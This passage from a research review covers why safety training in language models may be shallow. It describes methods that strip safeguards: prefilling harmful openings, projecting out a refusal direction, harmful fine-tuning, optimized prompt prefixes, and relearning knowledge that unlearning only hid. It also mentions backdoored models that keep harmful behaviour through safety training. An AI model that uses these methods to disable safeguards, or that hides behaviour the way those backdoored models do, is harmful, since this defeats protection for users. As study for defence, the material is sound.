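The sum runs over every possible next token v, and D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones in both Llama and Gemma.

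Part of this decline may have little to do with safety. Far into a set of instructions, the preceding text narrows down the next word, so any two competent models will tend to agree. Qi and colleagues note that Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline outside safety. A test of behaviour is more convincing. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama 2 chat model five tokens into a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. The figure was 57.0% when they started it forty tokens in, and zero without such a start. The remaining 43% at forty tokens may not all be recoveries, because an answer rated 4 out of 5 for harmfulness did not count as harmful.

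Training methods offer an explanation. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to explain a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it would need to recover from. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds a mathematical cause: the signal that adjusts the weights is concentrated on early positions in the answer and weakens at later ones, so training stops before the model has fully learned what to do at those later positions.

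Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to refer to positions in the output, not to how many weights changed or in which layers.

### A new step on top of an old ability

To find out whether fine-tuning deletes an ability, researchers must know exactly what the model could do beforehand. That is difficult with a chatbot, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, most often the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s, as it had already learned to do, and adding one.

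Jain and colleagues call an added step like this a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), and anyone who looks only at its answers may think that f has gone. They looked for f in three ways:

- A linear probe could usually still read the number of *a*'s from the model's activations.
- Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons made the model better at counting *a*'s and worse at its new task, as one would expect if those neurons were the wrapper.
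- Retraining the model on its original task brought the old ability back faster than a comparison model could learn it.

The probe results are the weakest of the three because Jain and colleagues define a capability as something a linear readout can recover from some layer. By that definition, a successful probe is enough to show that the capability is present, even if the model no longer uses the recovered information.

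Models relearned to count *a*'s faster if they had often counted *b*'s in pretraining. Those models took 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had rarely counted *b*'s, and relied on the wrapper, took about 3,000. The comparison model, which had learned to count *b*'s but not *a*'s, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The wrapper models needed about a third fewer steps than that, which is evidence that they kept some of the old ability. If the ability had only been switched off, they should have relearned it much faster. Fine-tuning with a tenfold higher learning rate did more damage to the old ability in some versions, so the wrapper is a typical result of gentle fine-tuning but not of fine-tuning in general.

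A second experiment came closer to safety training. Jain and colleagues trained language models to write simple children's stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them not to write twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. Their control was a model that had never seen a story with a twist. Of the six versions of the fine-tuned model, two began at the same level as the control:

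| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and the difference between 31% and 44% may be only two stories. All six versions were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps, which is more persuasive than any single percentage. However, four of the six are poor examples of suppression, because they still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any retraining.

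Jain and colleagues inferred that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose. Qi and colleagues later found this in one chatbot but not in another. After fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, the Llama 2 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples undid most refusals in both models.

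### Toxic neurons that training left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined preference training directly, using DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Each of this model's 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons. The block receives a vector x and adds the following to it:

Σ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is a neuron's key vector, which determines when the neuron is active, and vᵢ is its value vector, which the neuron contributes. The function σ turns negative numbers into nearly zero. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments, then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these raised the probability of swear words or insults.

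They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, stopping after about 6,000 pairs, when it was no longer improving. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights in every part of the network barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training. The toxic value vectors were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift that moved x out of the region where the toxic neurons respond.

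Suppose a toxic neuron has the key vector k = (1, 0) and receives the input x = (0.5, 2). Then x·k is 0.5 and the neuron is active. If training shifts x by (−0.6, 0), x·k becomes −0.1 and the neuron contributes almost nothing, although its key and value haven't changed. When Lee and colleagues amplified seven of the toxic neurons in the trained model, its toxicity score returned to 0.458, so the neurons could evidently still do what they had done before. This doesn't prove that amplifying them exactly reversed the training, since amplifying toxic neurons might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic.

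The experiment also shows that small changes in weights are poor evidence that little has changed, since in this case they more than halved the model's toxicity.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether quieting the toxic neurons could account for the whole effect. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each untreated model, they took the 256 most toxic neurons and set their activations to the average values from the trained version. If DPO worked by quieting these neurons, this should have reproduced most of the improvement:

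| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

In all four models, most of the improvement came from elsewhere. DPO slightly shifted the activations of all the neurons in these blocks. Slightly more than half of the shifts moved the output away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. Applying only the shifts away from toxicity reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and about 85% and 94% as much in Llama and Gemma.

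The value vectors hardly changed in any of the four models, so that part of the 2024 finding still holds. But the correction undermines the simpler account in which training bypasses a few toxic components. The wrapper that Jain and colleagues found was local, often a handful of neurons in the later half of the network, while DPO's changes were spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because preference training penalizes moving too far from the original model, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. Preference training may therefore not be shallow in terms of the layers and components it changes.

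### Behaviour that researchers planted

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave harmfully only in response to a trigger, and showed in 2024 that this behaviour could persist through standard safety training. Barez and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that such training is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while doing so serves some other aim.

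The result is good evidence that a model can keep a behaviour through safety training meant to remove it. It is weaker evidence about behaviour that models pick up on their own. The researchers planted the behaviour and tied it to a specific trigger, so safety training on ordinary prompts would seldom have produced an example to correct. A bad habit learned from web text would probably show up in many situations, which gives training more chances to change it. Still, behaviour that nobody planted can have something like a trigger, as with prejudice that appears only when a text is in a particular dialect. The experiment also can't show how often deceptive behaviour arises without anyone planting it.

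### Extending safety further into the answer

If safety training never covers the later parts of a harmful answer, developers can add examples that do. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. With forty tokens, the rates were 4.5% and 57.0%. Two kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training also succeeded less often on the same 330 requests, with rates falling from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's score on a test of general usefulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

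So safety training need not be shallow in this sense. But the new model had learned to refuse at more points, and the method does not remove what the model knows. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the refusals. Qi and colleagues reduced that risk with another method, which penalizes changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. A company can impose such a penalty when it fine-tunes models for its customers, but not when it publishes the weights.

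*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppresses unsafe answers about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, which is 2.7 times the 3.3 under standard DPO. The paper calls this much deeper alignment, but "stronger everywhere" would be more accurate, because the increase was about as large overall as in the later part of the answer. Standard DPO also had some effect well beyond the opening, since it averaged 3.3 over those later tokens.

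In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer it. The effect of the training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. The paper presents this as removing the single point of attack. The training does make the decision less dependent on a stock phrase, but the fading suggests that it would give little further protection once the model had wrongly decided to answer.

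These newer papers still treat shallow alignment as normal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes it as a known property of current models, but cites Qi and colleagues, who measured models from 2023 and 2024. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) adds its own test, with 100 harmful requests and harmful openings of increasing length, and concludes that safeguards at the beginning of an answer are far from adequate. This supports the claim for some models from 2025, but doesn't establish how shallow the training of the newest commercial chatbots is. Those may have been trained on recovery examples like the ones Qi and colleagues proposed.

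*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn into the middle of an answer and probes the model's activations there. In these activations, harmful answers become easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they get longer, even though the model can continue writing them. The method uses this information, which training failed to connect to the model's behaviour, to stop a harmful answer at any point.

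### Starting in pretraining

All these methods work on a model that has already been pretrained. Developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, or add text that demonstrates safe behaviour, so that the model learns safety from the start. The superficial alignment hypothesis gives a reason to try this, since it holds that a model learns most of what it knows during pretraining.

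Leaving material out of the training data would have different effects from adding safe examples. Jain and colleagues' control model, which had never seen a plot twist, is a small test of leaving material out. It learned twists more slowly than the models that had been trained to avoid them, which suggests that leaving material out prevents some learning that fine-tuning doesn't remove. But it had caught up by 3,000 steps. Twists in children's stories are simple to learn, and dangerous expertise might take much longer.

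Adding safe examples might make safe behaviour more durable by building it into the abilities that fine-tuning tends to leave alone. It wouldn't remove knowledge, because a model that has read many warnings about a poison still knows about the poison. The wrapper results also suggest that the durability has a limit. If fine-tuning can hide a harmful ability without deleting it, it could also hide a safe habit, which would remain in the model without affecting its behaviour.

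## Refusal as a direction in activation space

Lee and colleagues brought a model's toxicity back by amplifying seven neurons. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an even simpler control for refusals. They studied 13 chat models with public weights, from five families and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that refusal in each model depended largely on a single direction in its activations.

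### One direction in thirteen chat models

To estimate the direction, the researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the averages:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gave a candidate direction for each place in the network where they recorded activations. They kept the one that controlled refusals best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

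Projecting r out of the activations, as hard debiasing does with the gender direction, made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding r made the models refuse requests they would normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

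The projection changed little else. Scores on most general tests dropped by less than 1% on average, although every model did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A treated model could still write out a standard refusal when asked to repeat one, so the projection wasn't just blocking certain phrases. It also didn't give a model knowledge it lacked. When asked how to make a bomb, the treated Gemma 7B model gave a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid, and the classifier marked the answer as safe.

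In another test, the treated Llama 2 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without Meta's default safety guidelines in the prompt, and to 22.6% with them. Something other than r could evidently still stop the model from answering. The same guidelines made little difference to two treated Qwen models, so the role of r varies between models.

The finding also means that developers who publish a model's weights cannot rely on its refusals to survive tampering.

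### The reverse of the gender direction

Researchers projected a direction out of word embeddings to remove bias, but most of the bias remained in other parts of the vectors. In chat models, by contrast, the direction carries the fix itself, which is the refusal behaviour learned in safety training. Researchers could easily isolate and remove this behaviour, leaving the models still able to answer harmful requests.

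The two directions also come from different comparisons. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated theirs from pairs such as woman and man, not from the stereotyped words they wanted to treat, so "nurse" and "engineer" could still differ in other ways after the projection. Arditi and colleagues calculated r from the harmful and harmless instructions, so removing it, like mean projection, gives the two groups the same average where they measured r. By the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear predictor there can then do better than a constant one on those examples.

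But information about harm could remain at other tokens or layers, where the two groups may differ along another direction. This possibility affects how to interpret the result, because a model that no longer refuses might have stopped recognizing harmful requests, or might still recognize them and answer anyway.

### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

Arditi and colleagues named r for its effect on refusals and did not claim to know what it represents, though they noted that it might stand for something like harm or danger. They also found it in four base models, where activations for harmful prompts pointed along r much more than activations for harmless ones did. These models had not yet learned to refuse, so safety training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

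In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two possibilities in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few markers after the user's message, and the researchers compared activations at the end of the message with activations at the end of the prompt, after the markers. They focused on the models' mistakes. When a model had answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the message, but those for accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When a model had refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the message, but those for refused requests at the end of the prompt. The activations at the end of the message thus distinguished harmful from harmless requests even when the model responded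 wrongly.

They then calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%.

Because the harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, along the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

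The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. A push towards refusal might produce that word even if it also made the model judge the request as more harmful.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Like the projection, this training removed the refusals, and the models began to answer new harmful requests. Their activations at the end of the message hardly changed and still marked these requests as harmful, so in this case the recognition clearly survived.

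Zhao and colleagues turned that recognition into a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests. On Qwen2, the detector caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. It did worse on requests hidden in jailbreak templates, catching 53.5% to Llama Guard's 91.4%. Persuasive wording sometimes made the activations represent a harmful request as harmless, so this information isn't always reliable. Still, the harmfulness information that survives can help a developer catch misuse, whereas the gender information that survived debiasing was the problem.

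### Several directions, and cones of them

The claim that a *single* direction controls refusal has not held up as well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) used optimization instead of a difference of means to search for vectors that increase refusals when added, prevent refusals when projected out, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. On average, projecting out a direction found this way lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less than projecting out the difference of means, so part of the earlier damage probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

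They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone contains every vector that can be made by adding non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors:

R = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}

A cone with two basis vectors is the wedge between them. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

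The refusal cone does not make refusal harder to remove than Arditi and colleagues thought. Projecting out just one of its directions is often enough to get an answer, so having more of them gives an attacker more choices. INLP, by contrast, had to delete many gender directions because a classifier could use any that remained.

The directions in a cone might also all act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even when two directions are perpendicular, projecting out one can weaken the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter independence condition: projecting out either direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition. Each new direction had less effect by itself, but projecting out several together had more effect than projecting out one,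 which suggests that refusal relies on more than one mechanism. They acknowledge that they optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

Chatbots also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal directions were similar across types of risk. The two results are compatible because Joad and colleagues' safety categories also resembled one another more than they resembled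 the rest.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing directions showed larger differences between them. Projecting out the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that adding a direction hides the structure of refusal and makes it look as if it has a single control.

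Arditi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024, but researchers also apply the method to somewhat newer ones. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) calculates a refusal direction for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B as a difference of means and uses it to measure how close a question comes to triggering a refusal. These are still small open models, however, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to larger or proprietary systems. Refusal may also work differently in models that reason at length before answering.

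### Why zero is not neutral

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) propose another correction in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Projection sets the refusal component to zero, which they point out is an arbitrary choice. Suppose the component along r averages 5 for harmless requests and 9 for harmful ones. Projection sets it to 0 for both, which is further from the harmless average than 9 was. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant allows an edit to set the component to 5 instead. Karvonen and Marks made a similar correction when they edited race and gender in hiring decisions, but they used the midpoint between two groups.

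Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, produced strings of digits and word fragments after ordinary projection but coherent text after the affine edit. Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on ten models and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than adding a direction, whose effect depends on how strongly the prompt already calls for a refusal. Control was still imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, the edit worked best when they moved the component somewhat past the two averages, which may mean that their direction was slightly wrong or that projection does not remove all the information.

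### Steering as a special case of LEACE

Researchers call such edits steering when they use them to change what a model does. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that steering by projection is a special case of LEACE, the optimal linear eraser. The proof makes two assumptions about the activations:

- Their mean is zero.
- Their covariance matrix is the identity, meaning that they vary equally in every direction and that no two of their coordinates are correlated.

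For two classes, LEACE normally needs two directions, the best classifier's and the difference between the class means. The second assumption makes them parallel, and the first leaves no overall mean to subtract. If s is the shared direction scaled to length 1, LEACE reduces to

x′ = x − (x·s)s

This is ordinary projection. Under these assumptions, it removes the linear information about the concept with the smallest average change to the activations that any affine edit can achieve.

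Real activations generally don't meet these conditions. Marshall and colleagues note that activations often lie far from zero and vary much more in some directions than in others. Projecting out the difference of means still makes the concept linearly unreadable, but without these conditions, the edit isn't guaranteed to be as small as possible. It may therefore do unnecessary damage, as it did in the recurrent network.

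The theorem concerns the information in one set of vectors and does not predict how a model will behave after the edit. In preliminary experiments, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE did not improve their control over refusals and often made it worse. An eraser can be optimal by the theorem's measure without being the best way to change behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that removing gender information from a classifier's vectors did not reliably make its decisions fairer.

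### Does a simple control mean shallow safety?

Arditi and colleagues wrote that the simplicity of the refusal mechanism raises concerns about the robustness of current alignment techniques. The concern is justified, since they could disable refusals without retraining the model. But the geometry doesn't show that the models' safety is entirely superficial, because disabling refusals doesn't reveal how well a model recognizes harmful requests.

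Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that in language models, too, a simple control can govern an ability that draws on much of what the model has learned. A single direction can shift a model's judgement of harm, just as one can shift its refusals, yet the judgement seems to rest on more than keywords. The researchers also tested their detector on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, many of which resemble harmful ones on the surface. It classified between 78.5% and 100% of them correctly, depending on the model.

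A more complicated control mechanism would not show that safety was deep either. Refusal cones have several dimensions, and researchers can still disable refusals by projecting out one direction. The number of directions describes how researchers can intervene on a behaviour. Depth here means removal instead of suppression, and it depends on how much effort it takes to recover what the behaviour was hiding.

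By that standard, refusal training suppresses dangerous abilities. The treated models gave harmful answers without learning anything new, and fine-tuning on a few examples has a similar effect. The weak part of these models appears to be the connection between recognizing a harmful request and declining it. Strengthening that connection would make refusals harder to remove but leave the dangerous knowledge in place.

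## Unlearning that hides knowledge

Safety researchers turned to unlearning as a way to delete the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. If a model has no knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, nobody can extract it, even with access to the weights. Deleting knowledge after training also looked more practical than keeping it out. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) call it nearly impossible to discard all the harmful material in the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, they tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model, and concluded that current methods mostly obscure it without deleting it.

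### How RMU works and how WMDP scores it

The most notable unlearning method for safety is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 along with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

RMU uses two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, such as enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the retain set covers knowledge worth keeping, such as general biology. Training adjusts the weights of a few neighbouring layers to make this sum small:

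L = mean over forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's activation on a text x at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation on the same text. u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pushes the activations for every dangerous text towards the same meaningless vector, while the second keeps the activations for harmless texts where they were.

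So when someone asks the treated model about a dangerous pathogen, its later layers receive something close to noise, and the model tends to write gibberish. But the training doesn't change those later layers, so any knowledge they hold should still be there.

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Łucki and colleagues used 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They counted whichever option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it would write, so a model couldn't appear ignorant just by refusing. A model with no relevant knowledge should score about 25%. To check whether unlearning had damaged the model's other knowledge, they also ran MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

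RMU does very well by these measures. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, from 64.4% to 29.9%, eliminating about seven eighths of the model's advantage over guessing. The MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

### What ten harmless texts brought back

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU with two other treatments of the same model. One was DPO, which they used as ordinary safety training by teaching the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The other was negative preference optimization (NPO), a general unlearning method that only pushes the unwanted answer down:

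L = (2/β) log[1 + (p/p₀)^β]

In this formula, p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the original probability, and β is a constant. The push weakens as p falls, so the model is less likely to collapse than if it were simply trained to get the answer wrong.

They then tried to recover the biology knowledge, assuming that the attacker has the weights. The table gives scores on the biology questions:

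| Test | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary WMDP test | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Projecting out a direction at each layer | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
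| Deleting a small share of the weights | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The ordinary test can't distinguish unlearning from refusal training. DPO, which only taught the model to refuse, got the lowest score of the three. One method outperforms the others, but Łucki and colleagues left it out because it puts a filter in front of the model instead of changing the weights.

The fine-tuning result is the most damaging. After training on ten texts from the retain set, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly. Ten texts chosen for being harmless can't have taught the model 400 answers about dangerous biology, even though the retain set includes general biology and so is not quite as unrelated as Łucki and colleagues say. After training on 1,000 of these texts, all three treated models recovered completely.

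Projection gives equally direct evidence. For each layer, the researchers took the difference between the average outputs of the original and treated models on hazardous questions, then projected it out while the treated model ran. This adapts the method Arditi and colleagues used against refusals by using a separate direction at each layer. The RMU model then scored slightly above the original. Projection doesn't change the weights, so they must still have held the knowledge. RMU is probably so vulnerable to projection because it pushes the model's activations in the same direction for every dangerous text.

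Reading the intermediate layers gave the opposite ranking. The technique, called the logit lens, treats each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into a prediction. It recovered almost nothing from any layer of the RMU model, but a good deal from the DPO model. Someone who relied on it would conclude that RMU had removed the knowledge and DPO hadn't. RMU gets this result because the noise keeps the model from processing the question, so it never computes the answer and the answer doesn't appear in its activations. A classifier could find the leftover gender information in debiased word vectors, but the RMU model's remaining knowledge is in its weights, and the logit lens doesn't find it in the activations.

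Earlier researchers had also reported that automated searches for jailbreak prompts didn't work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues point out that the noise interferes with the search, so a failed search shows little about what knowledge remains in the model. With an adapted search, they found prefixes that worked across many questions. Elazar and Goldberg ran into a similar problem in 2018, when an adversary's failure to detect race in tweets showed little about whether another classifier could detect it.

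These scores may overstate the danger. RMU's designers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, and most of these attacks need access to the model's weights. A high WMDP score also doesn't mean that the model gives useful help. Some prefixes made the RMU model talk normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident, and the prefixes with the best scores didn't always restore normal conversation. NPO resisted the attacks better than the other methods, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

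When discussing earlier work, Łucki and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 paper to show why careful evaluation matters. So at least one group working on AI safety explicitly treated the word-embedding result as a precedent.

### Retraining on half of the facts

Deeb and Roger ran the stricter relearning test, in which they retrained a model on some of the forgotten facts and checked whether unrelated forgotten facts also returned.

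Suppose a model has been trained to forget the founding dates of 100 organizations and scores 25% on four-option questions about them. After retraining on 50 of the dates, a model that had lost the other 50 would still score about 25% on those. If the model scores 70% on them instead, it must have kept many of those dates.

This design works because retraining should affect hidden knowledge and deleted knowledge differently. A method that hides knowledge is likely to block all of it in the same way, as RMU does with noise, so retraining that removes the block for half of the facts will tend to remove it for the rest. If the method had deleted each fact separately, relearning one would not help the model recover another. The facts must also be independent, so a set of dates suits the design better than the steps of a chemical process, where knowing some steps can help the model guess the others.

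Deeb and Roger found that RMU and two other methods failed this test. Łucki and colleagues, working at about the same time, see the result as support for their own. They kept their retraining texts far from the forgotten subject, while Deeb and Roger drew theirs from the subject itself. This makes the attack stronger, but the split is then needed to show that the retraining taught nothing relevant.

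Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because if the second group of facts doesn't come back, the model may have lost them or the researcher may not have retrained it in the right way.

### Knowledge in the embedding table

One possible reason for these failures is that unlearning methods edit the wrong parts of a model, or too few of them. Most methods change the blocks of neurons, where much of the model's factual knowledge appears to be stored. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) point out that the token embeddings also hold some knowledge, and suggest that this knowledge helps a model relearn what was removed.

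Their method, EMBER, edits that table. It first approximates the embeddings of tokens from a set of relevant and neutral texts as sums of shared directions, with each direction active in only 1% of the tokens. It keeps the directions that are mostly active in tokens specific to the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and asks a language model to confirm that they fit. For each affected token t, it then subtracts the part that those directions contribute:

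e_t′ = e_t − δ Σ Y_{i,t} z_i

Here e_t is the token's embedding, z_i is a direction that belongs to the concept, Y_{i,t} is how much of it the token contains, and δ sets the strength of the edit. The formula resembles hard debiasing, which Suslik and colleagues mention as background. But hard debiasing changed every word it classed as neutral, while EMBER changes at most 174 of Llama's tokens. In one example, a treated model could no longer identify the main character of Harry Potter but could still describe Prince Harry.

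Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, from golf to heroin. Their relearning test follows Deeb and Roger's but is less strict. They retrained the models on paragraphs about the concept that leave out the answers to the test questions. The paragraphs could still help a model rule out some wrong options, so part of any recovery may be new learning. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where 25% is chance:

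| Treatment | After unlearning | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| Neuron edits and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

CRISP is a recent method that trains a model to suppress the features most active on the unwanted concept. The last row shows the researchers' own full method, which also projects concept directions out of the weights of the neuron blocks.

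Adding EMBER to RMU roughly halved the recovery, from 47 points to 25. The embedding layer therefore seems to be part of the problem, but most of the knowledge is elsewhere, since the model still scored 45.8% with EMBER alone. The full method did much better than any other, with a final score only ten points above chance.

Even with this result, EMBER may not have removed the knowledge. It edits English tokens, so the model may be able to reach the concept through another language. Suslik and colleagues also acknowledge that, in models that use the same embedding table for input and output, an attacker could in principle rebuild the edited embeddings from an intact copy. EMBER may also work partly by disconnecting words from knowledge that remains in later layers. If so, longer or different retraining might reconnect them.

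The same experiments show that unlearning results depend heavily on the question format. When Llama wrote its own answers, RMU lowered its score from 67.1% to 4.2%, far below the score expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions. After CRISP, the smaller Gemma 2 2B scored 2.1% on written answers but 32.9% on multiple choice. A model can evidently stop producing an answer that it still recognizes, so an evaluation that uses only written answers will make unlearning look more complete than a multiple-choice test would.

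### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to sort unlearning methods directly into those that suppress knowledge and those that delete it. They worked with image classifiers, where the task is simpler because the model only has to forget a single class, such as birds. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images, fine-tuned it on one of two ten-class datasets, and applied 12 methods to make it forget one class.

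To look for leftovers, they used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that are active mainly for the forgotten class. They then showed the same picture to the original and treated models and replaced each of these features in the treated model with

new value = treated + 10 × (original − treated)

If the treated model's remaining layers then labelled the picture correctly, Jang and colleagues concluded that the method had only suppressed the class. Eight of the 12 methods failed in this way on both datasets, with accuracy on the forgotten class rising above 80% at one or more layers, although most of them had scored 0% on the usual test. The clearest success was EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers and kept accuracy on the forgotten class at 0% everywhere.

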